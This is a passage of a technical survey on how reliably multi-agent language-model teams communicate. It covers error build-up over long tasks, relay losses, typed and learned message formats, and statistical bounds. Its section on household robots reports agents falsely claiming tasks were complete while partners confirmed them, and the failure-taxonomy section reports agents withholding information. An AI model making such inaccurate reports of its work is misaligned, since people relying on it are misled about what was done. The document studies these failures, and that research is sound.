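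## Reliability across repeated messages and long tasks

Testing the survey's third premise, that variable messages are incompatible with long tasks, first requires deciding what "reliable" means.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Researchers use the word for at least four different things:

1. Consistency: the same evidence leads to messages with the same meaning.
2. Truth: what the message says about the world is correct.
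3. Correct use: the receiver takes the right action after reading the message.
4. Task success: the team has reached its goal by the end.

Consistency, truth and correct action can each hold while another fails. An observer that writes "room 1" whatever it sees is consistent but wrong three times in four. An observer that looks at the same scene twice and writes "The casualty is in room 3" and then "The walls are green" tells the truth both times but isn't consistent. A true message leads to the wrong action if the observer numbers the rooms from the west and the receiver counts from the east. The receiver can also go to the right room after a false message, for example if the message names room 4 but the receiver hears the casualty calling from room 3.

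Task success can also differ from the other three. In the kitchen of Seo and colleagues, every message takes time, so two agents could exchange only true messages, act correctly on all of them, and still not finish the meal. Conversely, a rescuer that enters the wrong room can often leave and try the next one, so the error need not make the task fail.

A test of one property therefore gives little evidence about the others. Semantic entropy measures only consistency. Xie and colleagues measured correct use by replaying stored messages to different receivers, but they tested only one step at a time.

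### Twenty messages in a row

Suppose a task needs twenty messages, each is right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The probability that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that to 95% would require each message to be right with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.74%, which means cutting the error rate per message from 5% to about 0.26%.

If errors are not independent, the error rate per message determines very little about how many tasks are free of errors. Suppose the observer misreads the floor plan in 5% of buildings, names the wrong room in every message about those buildings, and makes no other mistakes. Each message is still right 95% of the time, but now 95% of tasks are free of errors. If instead every task has 20 messages and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is wrong, each message is again right 95% of the time, but no task is free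 of errors.

The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, however the errors depend on each other (the union bound). Twenty messages with an error rate of 0.25% each therefore have a combined risk of at most 5%. With this bound, keeping the risk within 5% requires 99.75% reliability per message, barely more than the 99.74% needed if errors are independent, so a designer who can reach 99.75% doesn't need to assume independence.

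Tan and colleagues found that language models often repeat their errors. The share of error-free tasks may therefore be higher than 36%, but repetition also makes errors harder to correct by asking the model again.

Correction can matter as much as the original error rate. If the team catches and fixes 90% of the wrong messages before anyone acts on them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 0.5% of messages, and about 90% of tasks have no uncorrected error. To raise that share of tasks to 95%, the team would have to catch and fix about 95% of the wrong messages.

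In some tasks, a team can also succeed despite errors if it fixes them later. Suppose a team starts on track and at each step has a 5% chance of going wrong if it is on track, or a 50% chance of recovering if it is not. After twenty steps, it has about a 91% chance of being on track, but only a 36% chance of never having gone wrong. The first chance matters for a search that only has to end in the right room, and the second matters for a procedure in which any mistake is irreversible.

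### Errors that survive the next step

Xie and colleagues describe this persistence with a single number, D_t, which stands for the unresolved discrepancy in the team's shared state at step t, such as a wrong edit in a file or an outdated plan. They assume that it changes as follows:

D_{t+1} = k_t + λ_t · max(D_t − q_t, 0)

- **k_t** is the new discrepancy that arises at step t.
- **q_t** is the amount that the team repairs.
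- **λ_t** is the carry factor, which determines how much of the unrepaired discrepancy persists to the next step.

Their Proposition 7 compares two runs that have the same values of k, q and λ but start with different discrepancies, for instance because one contains an extra error. Let Δ_t be the difference. As long as the discrepancy in both runs stays larger than the amount the team repairs, the difference after h steps is

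Δ_{t+h} = λ_t · λ_{t+1} · … · λ_{t+h−1} · Δ_t

The proof subtracts one run's equation from the other's, which cancels k and q and leaves only multiplication by the carry factor λ. After five steps, about 3% of the extra error remains if λ is 0.5, and all of it remains if λ is 1. If λ is 1.2, the extra error grows to about 2.5 times its original size. If the repairs at some step cover the whole discrepancy in both runs, the difference disappears permanently.

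The carry factor plays a similar role to the number ρ in Chauhan and Bera's theorem on long horizons, but Xie and colleagues assume their equation instead of deriving it from a model of the team. They tested the idea by inserting errors into agents' runs. On LongCLI-Bench, a test of long command-line programming tasks, performance stayed lower in later steps, and a repair closed only part of the gap. Outdated observations also lowered later performance on this benchmark, even without an inserted error. In one set of ToolSandbox tasks, the damage was mostly local, and the agents recovered once they received fresh observations. The results fit the idea that some tasks carry errors forward more than others, but Xie and colleagues didn't estimate λ, so they haven't tested the multiplication itself.

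The assumption that the values of k are equal is doubtful for agents that write to one another. A false message stays in the log, which becomes part of the next prompt, so the next message may add a new falsehood based on the first.

Still, the model shows that the third premise is too strong as a general claim. If each step adds only a limited discrepancy and the carry factor stays well below 1, the total discrepancy stays limited however long the task is. Variable messages can therefore work in a long task if the environment or the agents remove old errors quickly enough, but someone would have to show that this happens with free text.

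### Losses along a chain

In a relay, each agent sees only the message from the agent before it. Let M_0 be the evidence of the first agent and M_1 to M_L the successive messages. Ao and colleagues prove that the extra log loss of an ideal reader at the end, compared with one that has M_0, is

I(Y;M_0|M_1) + I(Y;M_1|M_2) + … + I(Y;M_{L−1}|M_L)

Each term is the information about the target that one hand-over destroys. In the four-room case, suppose every hand-over has a 5% chance of changing the room number to one of the other three at random. The first hand-over destroys about 0.37 bits, the second 0.25 and the third 0.20. Later ones destroy less because less information remains. After twenty hand-overs, the right number arrives 44% of the time. This is higher than the 36% chance that no hand-over changes the number, because a later change sometimes restores it.

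Ao and colleagues then ran relays of language models on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions with four options each. With GPT-4.1-mini, the results were:

| Number of agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

With o4-mini, a reasoning model, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for three.

The experiment's design, rather than error build-up, explains much of the fall in these figures. Only the first agent saw the question and its four options. In the three-agent relay, this agent had to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant, without answering it. The second agent had to reason about the options from this analysis, and the third chose a letter from the second agent's text. If the first message leaves out the options, no later agent can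 recover them. Most of the loss therefore came with the first hand-over, and the relay of three did no worse than the relay of two. Most real teams would also pass on the original task.

The 22.5% is also below the 25% expected from random guessing. Missing information can't explain this by itself, because an agent that knows nothing can still guess, but misleading messages or unusable answers might explain it.

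In another comparison, on 50 of the questions, three-agent relays were right 58.1% of the time when they passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on four probabilities, one for each option. Ao and colleagues conclude that the more structured format preserves more of what the decision needs. But the first agent in the probability relay estimated how likely each option was to be correct, so in effect it answered the question, and the last stage only had to pick the letter with the highest number. The prose agent had instructions not to answer. The 17-point difference therefore reflects both the format and what each agent was allowed to say. A prose message such as "Almost certainly C, otherwise B" might have done as well as the probabilities.

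Even the probability relay's shortfall relative to the single agent is hard to interpret. The single agent was prompted to think step by step, while the first agent in the relay had to output only four numbers, so some of the loss may have occurred before any message was sent.

The results for individual questions support the theory better. Ao and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave the four options when it read the question directly with those it gave at the end of the relay. Accuracy tended to drop more on questions where the two sets of probabilities differed more, with a correlation of 0.72 for three agents and 0.44 for five.

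For an ideal reader, only new evidence can make up for information a chain has lost, and not every added source provides it. In Ao and colleagues' experiments, access to Wikipedia didn't raise accuracy on exam questions above 90.7%, but a lookup tool raised accuracy on questions about invented entities from 24.3% to 82.7%.

They also work out when a team should hand a case to a person. If human review has an expected loss of 0.1, including its cost and the reviewer's own mistakes, the team should ask for review exactly when the best automatic action has an expected loss above 0.1. The number of messages and disagreement between agents are reasons for review only if they change this estimate.

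### Household robots that talk

Relays isolate the loss at each hand-over, but agents that share a world can also observe it directly. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, May 2026) tested whether talking helps two such agents. A four-legged robot and a humanoid share a simulated house and carry out tasks such as moving objects between rooms. They start in different rooms, and each keeps a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it has seen. Only the humanoid can clean, fill or switch on objects.

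One experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared silent agents with agents using four kinds of dialogue. Messages either took up a turn or could be sent along with an action, and the prompt told the agents to write either sparingly or often.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Requirements met | Conflict rate | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Costly, sparing | 52.9% | 71.6% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
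| Costly, often | 47.1% | 61.5% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free, sparing | 41.2% | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| Free, often | 39.2% | 41.0% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

The conflict rate is the share of joint decisions in which both agents chose the same action on the same target. Dialogue nearly eliminated these conflicts, but the agents completed fewer tasks. Duplicated work may have served as a backup for the silent agents. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large showed the same pattern. Their completion rates fell by 36.8 and 5.0 percentage points, respectively, when agents could send costly messages.

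The sample size is unclear. The paper reports 80 tasks, but four of the five completion rates in its table are impossible with 80. All five are possible with 51 tasks, if 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 were completed. The reported significance levels need checking for the same reason. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used two measures of overlap to test whether dialogue made the agents' views of the world more alike. Observation convergence is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number that at least one has seen. Belief convergence also counts things an agent has only heard about from its partner. Subtracting observation convergence from belief convergence is meant to isolate the effect of dialogue. When messages carried a penalty and agents sent few, the difference was −0.15, so dialogue seemed to make their views less alike.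 When the researchers excluded mentions of things neither agent had seen, the difference was +0.19.

Of 511 mentions in the costly, sparing condition, 337 (66%) were of things neither agent had seen, and 110 were of things both had seen. Only 59 (12%) were of things the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. With free messages, that share fell to 8%, and agents often repeated nearly identical status reports.

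Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the lower success mainly on mentions of unseen things, which they describe as hallucinated or forecast. Their measure exaggerates the problem. It adds a mentioned object to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's, so the overlap between their beliefs falls when one agent first mentions an object that neither has seen, and rises again if the partner mentions it in reply. It also counts "I'll look for the lamp" the same way as a false claim to have found the lamp. The measure doesn't track whether the agents agree on where an object is or whether a job is done.

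Two of the recorded tasks show that dialogue can help or hurt. In one, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Silent agents met 33% of the requirements, and agents with costly messages met all of them. In the other, the agents had to gather a kettle, a lamp and a backpack in the entryway and then put them on a dining-room chair. Silent agents met 83% of the requirements, and agents with free messages met none.

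The errors began at the first step of the second task, when the robot falsely reported that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid had just failed to find the kettle but confirmed the report anyway. When the robot then wrote that it couldn't find the kettle, the humanoid insisted that this part was complete. They later agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and finished by reporting that they were putting the kettle on the chair. Both agents had evidence against the false message, but its presence in the log led to new false messages, which is the possibility that Proposition 7 leaves out.

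In several tasks with costly messages, one agent falsely claimed that the job was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped early. Silent agents on the same tasks finished the remaining parts.

### How often communication is to blame

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point for classifying failures in agent teams. Its taxonomy is based on 150 execution traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did. The conference version comes with more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups: problems in the specification or design of the system, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of results. According to Agent Communications Vault's notes on an early version of the paper, 42% of failures belonged to the first group and 37% to the second.

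It would be easy to read the 37% as the share of failures that communication causes, but "misalignment between agents" covers much more than messages. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same taxonomy and presents these shares for its own agents:

| Type of misalignment | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
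| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| The conversation starts over | 2.2% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% |

The group adds up to 32.3%, but its largest type can occur in an agent that works alone. Failing to ask, ignoring input and withholding information are the only types that clearly concern what agents tell one another or do with what they hear, and together they make up 9.5%. The tiny share for withholding information depends on the tasks, since it was the main problem on HiddenBench.

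Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, re-examined traces that the Cemri dataset labels as misaligned. They looked for cases in which one agent had clearly misjudged what another knew or intended, and in which they could identify a better action. They excluded 258 traces of mathematics problems because the "partner" was a program that only ran code. Of 242 other traces, 39 met their criteria. In one, a coding agent wrote a schedule with the time in hours and minutes, although the format allows only a whole number of hours, and the testing agent accepted it. The 39 cases are a lower limit on such misjudgements, because Ishfaq and Melo also rejected traces with ambiguous evidence.

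Some failures come from a message's format rather than its meaning. *MASLab* (2025) found that when the AgentVerse framework used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 22% to 57% of errors, depending on the set of questions, occurred because an agent's output didn't have the format the software required. Stricter formats or better parsing might prevent many of these errors without making the messages more informative.

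Other failures involve messages but are classified in a different group. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. The paper classifies this as inadequate checking, although the thin evidence reached the later agents through messages. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared, and the paper classifies this as a breakdown of communication.

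Annotators often disagree about such cases. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Before discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible causes, and its benchmark keeps several experts' judgements instead of reducing them to one.

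Automatic labels also miss errors. In *MASIF* (2026), a language model searched 1,828 traces for implicit failures. It recorded 383 in 165 runs of one system and only 1 in 42 runs of another. Two people checked 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only 5 of these were found by both.

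## Restricting messages so that existing theorems apply

Many theorems of decentralised control don't cover free text, because nobody knows exactly how the sender chooses its words and there are too many possible messages to search. A designer can remove both obstacles by limiting what agents may write. Engineers restricted agents' messages long before language models, and they soon disagreed about what makes a message correct.

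### Messages defined by what the sender believes

KQML grew out of a US defence research programme of the late 1980s. Each KQML message has a label for its purpose. In an example from Singh (1998), agent A uses the label "tell" to send agent B the content "raining". Labrou, Finin and Peng describe KQML and FIPA ACL, a language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, as the two fully specified languages of this kind. In FIPA ACL, an agent uses the label "inform" correctly only if it believes the content.

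*Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Wooldridge, 1998) asked whether an independent observer could check that a program follows a definition of messages based on agents' private mental states. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) explains why this is hard. The observer can read the program and its messages, but nobody knows how to determine whether a program believes, for example, that it is raining. Singh proposed to define messages by the interaction between agents instead.

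Wooldridge's solution replaces belief with a kind of knowledge that any program can have. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the system in which the agent's memory and its position in its program are the same as they are now. In the four-room case, an observer that sees the casualty in room 3 knows where the casualty is, but one that hears a clear call from room 3 doesn't, because one time in ten the casualty is elsewhere, and the observer's memory is the same either way.

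The language has four types of message, which let an agent inform another of a fact, ask whether something is true, commit to an action, or promise to refrain from one. To verify a team, an analyst writes a logical formula that describes every possible run of the team's programs, then proves from that formula that agents inform others only of facts they know. *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification* (Huget and Wooldridge, 2004) automated such checks for programs with finitely many states.

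This proof relies on a logic without probabilities, so the observer can report that it heard a call from room 3, but not that the casualty is probably there. Messages can also follow the rules and still be useless, for example if the observer only ever reports the colour of the walls.

Wooldridge's objection applies to language models if a designer defines their messages in terms of what the models believe. An engineer can inspect every number inside an open model, but there is no agreed test for which numbers amount to a belief about room 3. Sufficiency, minimality and reliability avoid this problem because they depend only on the evidence, the message, the receiver's decision and the target, all of which an outside observer can record.

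Wooldridge's definition of knowledge also works for language models if the text in the prompt counts as the agent's memory. The agent then knows whatever is true in every situation that could have produced that text, even if the model fails to work it out. In practice, there are far too many states to check one by one, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

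### A typed message for the four rooms

A typed message has fixed fields, each with a list of permitted values, so software can reject anything else. If there are few enough possible situations, an analyst can check each one to determine whether the format is sufficient.

Suppose that the observer in the four-room case also sees whether the door of the casualty's room is blocked. The receiver must choose a room and enter it by the door if it is open, or by the window if it is blocked. The observer can see 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 combinations of room, wall colour and door, and exactly one of eight actions is right in each. A short program lists the 64 cases, groups them by the message that the observer would send, and counts the right actions in each group:

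| Fields in the message | Possible messages | Cases per message | Right actions per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the building | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| Room | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Room, door | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Room, door, colour | 64 | 1 | 1 |

A format is sufficient if every message leaves only one right action, which rules out the first two rows. The format with room and door is also minimal, because no two of its messages call for the same action. The last format is sufficient but splits each group into eight for no benefit.

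This check doesn't need probabilities, because the evidence determines the right action in every case. If the evidence left some doubt, as with a faint call, the program would have to compare forecasts, and somebody would have to supply the probabilities behind them. The number of cases also doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so twenty facts give about a million cases and sixty give about 10^18.

With a small set of messages and a known rule for choosing them, the analyst can apply older results such as the RGMComm bound, or planning from common information if a model of the task is available. The proof covers only the rule that the analyst checked. That leaves no gap if a program copies the fields from reliable sensors. But a language model that fills them in from written notes may write "room 4" when the casualty is in room 3, and the software will accept it because it rejects only values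 outside the allowed set, such as "room 5".

With deterministic decoding, the analyst could run the model on all 64 prompts and compare each answer with the correct one. This would prove that the model fills in the fields correctly for those exact prompts. Adding a sentence to the notes or the message log creates a prompt that the check didn't cover.

### Suggesting an action instead of describing the evidence

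Asmar and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, restrict messages to a list that every team already has, its possible joint actions. At each step, an agent sends the joint action that it considers best given what it has seen. The receiver works backwards from the suggestion to what the sender must believe:

1. Before the task starts, a planning program computes a policy for each agent, as if that agent controlled the whole team but had only its own observations. It also computes a policy for a team that shares all its observations.
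2. The receiver keeps a list of the beliefs that the sender might hold. After each step, it extends the list with every observation the sender could have made.
3. When a suggestion arrives, the receiver deletes every belief under which the sender's policy would have suggested something else.
4. The receiver combines the remaining beliefs with its own and looks up the best joint action in the policy for fully shared observations.

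In the tests, one agent collects the suggestions, does this calculation and announces the joint action that everybody then carries out.

Suppose the observer hears a clear or a faint call from one of the four rooms, and its policy is to enter the room after a clear call but wait for a second team after a faint one. The observer can hold eight beliefs. The suggestion "enter room 3" leaves only one, a clear call from room 3. The suggestion "wait" leaves four, because a faint call from any room leads to the same suggestion. A receiver told to wait makes the right choice for now, but doesn't learn which room the faint call came from.

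The receiver never deletes the sender's true belief if it knows the sender's policy exactly, both agents start with the same belief, and every message arrives unchanged. The sender's suggestion is by definition its policy's output for its true belief, so that belief passes the test in step 3. If only one history of observations remains for each teammate, the receiver can work out exactly what a fully informed team would believe.

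The working program takes shortcuts that this argument doesn't cover. It merges similar beliefs and keeps at most 200 per teammate. It also combines beliefs by multiplying their probabilities, which is an approximation. Asmar and Kochenderfer leave to future work a bound on the loss compared with a fully informed team.

They tested the method on 20 versions of standard planning problems, with 2,000 runs of each. In several of the original problems, one agent's observations were enough to direct the whole team, so they also built harder versions. These are some of the average rewards for teams of two:

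| Problem | Everything shared | Belief region sent | Action sent | One agent's observations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 59.5 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 |
| Box pushing, noisy sensors | 204.3 | 203.2 | 199.8 | 178.8 |
| Mars rover, unknown start | 23.9 | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Meeting on 27 squares | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Suggested actions capture nearly all of the benefit of sharing everything in the tiger problem, but less than half in the Mars rover problem. A policy divides the possible beliefs into regions and assigns an action to each, and several regions can have the same action. When agents send the number of the region instead of the action (third column), the Mars rover team does as well as if it shared everything. The region number is still a very short message, but unlike the action, it distinguishes cases that call for the same action now and different actions later.

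A language model is a poor fit for this method as it stands, because the receiver would need an exact copy of the sender's policy. If random decoding leads the observer to suggest waiting after a clear call, even once in twenty, the receiver will delete the true belief. The receiver could instead lower the probability of each belief according to how unlikely the suggestion was under that belief, but then it would need the sender's message rule.

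Restricting messages to actions also excludes reasons. An agent can propose room 3 but can't mention that the floor there looks unsafe, unless the planning model already includes unsafe floors.

### A language model that writes the protocol and then leaves

*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents LMAC, a method that uses a language model only in the design stage. The model, usually GPT-4.1, reads a description of the task and of each number in the state and in the agents' observations. It then writes a short Python program that turns observations into messages. The agents are small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to act on these messages.

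To judge a protocol, Bae and colleagues train a separate network, the decoder, to reconstruct the full state from one agent's observations and messages. Let s be the true value of one number in the state, ŝ the decoder's estimate and α a threshold. The agent has recovered that number if

(ŝ − s)² ≤ α

They calculate how often each agent recovers each number, with and without messages, and return the results to the language model. The model's first revision aims to raise the recovery rates, and its second aims to reduce the differences between agents.

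In one test task, from the computer game StarCraft II, ten exploding units must reach an enemy together, but only a flying scout sees where the enemy is. In the first protocol, the scout sends the enemy's position relative to itself, which is of little use to a unit that doesn't know where the scout is. The recovery rates showed this problem, so the model added information about the scout's position and recent history. Some units still couldn't tell which teammates they were seeing, so the second revision added a fixed reference point and identity numbers.

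Across four StarCraft tasks, the average win rate was 68.5% with the first protocol, 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after two. More revisions brought little further improvement. The design stage used about 70,000 tokens and cost 23 cents.

Bae and colleagues trained the same agents with messages from two methods that learn their own signals, SMS and TarMAC, to separate the effect of the messages from that of the training method. On the scout task, agents won 96.2% of games with the designed protocol, 59.0% with SMS signals and 25.2% with TarMAC signals. On another map, they won 75.2%, 23.5% and 16.6%, respectively.

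The protocol is ordinary code, so an analyst can read exactly what each message contains. The same observations always produce the same message, which removes random decoding and prompt sensitivity from the running system. The protocol therefore meets the conditions for proofs such as the RGMComm bound, at least if the designer rounds the numbers in the messages to a finite set of values. Bae and colleagues don't prove such a bound, and their evidence that the messages are sufficient comes from experiments.

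Their recovery test is a loose measure of sufficiency. For most of the StarCraft tasks, α is 0.05, so if a coordinate runs from 0 to 1, an estimate can be off by 0.22, more than a fifth of the map, and still pass. A message may also fail the test even though it contains the information, because the information is in a form that this decoder can't use.

The target is also broader than the decision requires. If the state included the colour of the walls, failing to report it would count as a gap under the test. Chauhan and Bera's exact problems showed that aiming for accurate reconstruction can waste bits when they are scarce. LMAC's prompt specifies essential information only, but in the published first protocol for the scout task, 11 of the 14 numbers in each message are wasted on identifying the sender, which is always the scout.

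The protocol's win rate fell only slightly when the experimenters changed the map, from 75.2% to 73.4% with the starting positions switched and to 74.2% with reduced visibility. Both changes keep the same kinds of facts, though, so they don't test what happens when something occurs that the code has no variable for.

### Training agents to speak a small language

Agents can also learn to communicate in words whose meanings people have already set. LangGround, a 2024 method, trains agents by reinforcement learning while pulling their messages towards sentences that language models produced for similar situations. Chen and colleagues present it as a way to make messages useful for the task and readable by people. However, the messages are still lists of numbers, and being close to the numbers that represent a sentence doesn't guarantee that a receiver will act as if it had read the sentence.

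In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) have agents send actual words. For each task, they define a tiny language and rules that produce the correct description of any observation. In a hunting game, an agent that sees prey reports its position with words such as "North" or "North East". The agents learn to write these descriptions, understand them and play the game, all at once.

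Agents using the small language did better than agents with invented signals on all five tasks in the study, with an average of only 1.19 tokens per message. A version of LangGround was usually second best, but in a task where two agents had to find matching landmarks, it did about as badly as agents that couldn't communicate. Sending raw observations worked less well than using the small language, even though the observations contain more information, so a compact format seems to have made learning easier.

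Because the rules give a correct message for every observation, an analyst can separate two sources of loss. The first is the information that even a perfect message leaves out. For example, if nine names divided an 18-by-18 grid into regions of about equal size, each name would leave about 36 possible squares for a prey. The second source is the trained agent's departures from the rules. In the hunting game, agents that wrote their own messages did about as well as agents that received perfect ones, so this second loss was apparently small, though nobody proved that it is small for every observation.

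A shared vocabulary also helped when Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from separately trained teams. Performance fell only moderately, whereas Chauhan and Bera's separately trained teams, which used private codes, mostly failed when they had to work together. But agents in the hunting game can say only where prey is, so they can't describe a plan or a mistake.

### Language for planning, fixed signals for control

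Chen and colleagues suggest combining free language with stricter channels. Language models would plan, negotiate and summarise, while communication trained by reinforcement learning would handle the moment-to-moment control that has to be stable. They recommend structured formats when the stakes are high, and "protocol-aware natural language" instead of free chat. One of their examples is Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. It writes to other players in ordinary language, while a separately trained strategic policy keeps its messages consistent with its planned moves.

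The proposal makes sense where the control problem is small and well defined, because a designer can then enumerate the cases, as in the four-room example. The case for using learned signals in the control layer is weaker. Chen and colleagues themselves say that few guarantees exist for such signals. Chauhan and Bera's scripted sender did far better than their learned one when two robot arms carried a bar, and the comparison of LMAC's protocol with learned signals also favours a fixed design. The evidence therefore supports using fixed, readable protocols in the control layer and having agents learn how to respond to them.

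A guarantee for the control layer also doesn't cover the plan. If the planner sends the team to the right building 95% of the time, and the control layer then succeeds 99.9% of the time, the team succeeds about 94.9% of the time. Raising the control layer to 100% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Structure alone doesn't make a message more informative, either. In the connector example, calibrated probabilities were the tidier format, but they lost the information. The Mars rover team lost reward in the same way when its messages named only actions. In Ao and colleagues' relays, by contrast, probabilities did better than prose. A format needs to preserve the distinctions that the decision depends on, and a designer has to check this for each task.

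*CoAct* (2026) uses a different restriction. Its language-model agents search and calculate independently and write short messages to a shared memory, but they must agree before any of them changes the shared environment, for example by editing a customer's booking. Across four kinds of task, these teams did better than single agents and teams with unstructured communication, and they used fewer tokens than free discussion. Adding agents or using a stronger model didn't always help. Requiring agreement gives the team a chance to catch a bad message before it does damage, but it doesn't make the messages sufficient.

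### Situations that the format leaves out

All these proofs start from a list of possible situations. Suppose the observer finds two casualties, or sees that the floor of room 3 has collapsed. A format with fields for one room and one door can't express either, though a sentence of free text could. The observer has to pick a permitted value anyway, and the receiver gets a valid message with no sign that anything is wrong.

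Chen and colleagues suggest that a system fall back on learned protocols when it is uncertain. This could help when a language model is uncertain about a familiar situation. But a signal that agents learned in training has no reliable meaning in an unfamiliar situation, so the fallback would fail when the team needs it.

A designer could instead add the value "none of these" to the format. The receiver would then know that the proof doesn't apply, if the observer recognises that the situation isn't on the list. If the listed situations cover 98% of real buildings and the system handles all of them correctly, it fails at most 2% of the time. But the 98% has to come from data about real buildings, because going through the list can't show which cases are missing from it.

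Another option is a field for free-text notes, but it can invalidate the proof even for ordinary cases. If a language model reads the whole message, a note such as "the door may be stiff" could lead it to use the window when the door is open. To keep the proof, the designer can let a fixed program act on every message with ordinary values and pass the text to a language model only when the observer has chosen "none of these". The team can then report a collapsed floor without weakening the guarantee for the 64 listed cases. In all other cases, reliability depends on how well one model writes and another reads, which has to be measured.

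## Statistical guarantees for free text

A designer who doesn't want to restrict what agents write can try to bound how much the team loses because of its messages. The bound has to come from data about the running system or from assumptions about the agents.

### Summaries that predict what comes next

Agents often work from a shortened log of past messages and observations. Subramanian, Sinha, Seraj and Mahajan developed a test of whether such a summary is good enough to plan with, in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning in partially observed systems* (2022), one of several papers on the subject that *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) cites. A summary z of the full history h is an approximate information state if two conditions hold for every history and every action:

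- **Reward.** The expected reward predicted from z differs from the expected reward given h by at most ε.
- **Its own next value.** The distribution of the next summary, as predicted from z, lies within a total variation distance δ of its distribution given h.

Suppose a lone rescuer searches the four rooms one by one. A list of the rooms already searched meets both conditions exactly, because it determines the chance that the next room holds the casualty and how the list will change. A note of only the last room searched fails, because it is the same after searching rooms 1 and 2 as after searching rooms 3 and 2, although the chance of finding the casualty in room 1 is zero in the first case and one half in the second.

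If γ is the factor by which the team discounts each later reward, a team that plans with the summary loses at most

2(ε + γδB) / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy based on the full history. B is the difference between the highest and lowest long-run values in the simplified model. To see where this comes from, let e be the largest error in any estimated long-run value. One step adds at most ε from the reward and γδB from predicting the wrong next summary, and later steps add at most γe. So e ≤ ε + γδB + γe, which gives e ≤ (ε + γδB)/(1 − γ). The factor 2 appears because the planner may undervalue the best plan and overvalue the one it chooses.

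The bound guarantees a small loss only when ε and δ are very small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, a team can earn a total discounted reward of at most 20. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 8. To limit the loss to 1, a designer would need, for example, ε = 0.006 and δ = 0.001.

The common-information method extends the same argument to teams, because its imaginary coordinator faces a single-agent problem. A summary of the shared memory must then predict the reward and its own next value for every prescription the coordinator might give. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a bound of this type for the worst case that the uncertainty allows, without using probabilities. It leaves open how to construct good summaries other than by rounding the state.

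To show that a language model's notes qualify, an analyst would have to measure ε and δ, and δ is harder to measure. As with a changed prompt, differences in wording alone can push δ close to 1, unless the analyst groups notes by meaning and shows that the agents respond only to meaning. The conditions must also hold for every history, but a test covers only the histories that the team encounters. The decoder test in LMAC is fairly close to such a measurement, but it checks whether messages reveal the current state, not whether they predict rewards or later messages. Nobody appears to have measured ε and δ for notes written by a language model.

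### A list that usually contains the right answer

Conformal prediction promises less but doesn't need a model of the task. Suppose a language model reads the observer's notes and gives each room a probability. The method has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with known answers, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, record the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort these 99 numbers and choose a cut-off. For 90% coverage, this is the tenth lowest.
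4. In a new case, list every room whose probability reaches the cut-off.

The list contains the right room with at least 90% probability if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The model's probability for the right room in the new case is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and it misses the cut-off only if it ranks among the lowest ten.

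This works for any model, but a bad model produces long lists. The receiver learns nothing from a list of all four rooms, even though it always contains the right one. The 90% is also an average over cases, so the rate could be 99% in offices and much lower in warehouses.

### Robots that mention only what they are confident about

*CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide what robots should tell each other. Two simulated robots explore a furnished home, and each must answer three multiple-choice questions, such as whether the washing machine is on. The test set has 420 questions in 70 homes, and the calibration data come from 20 other homes.

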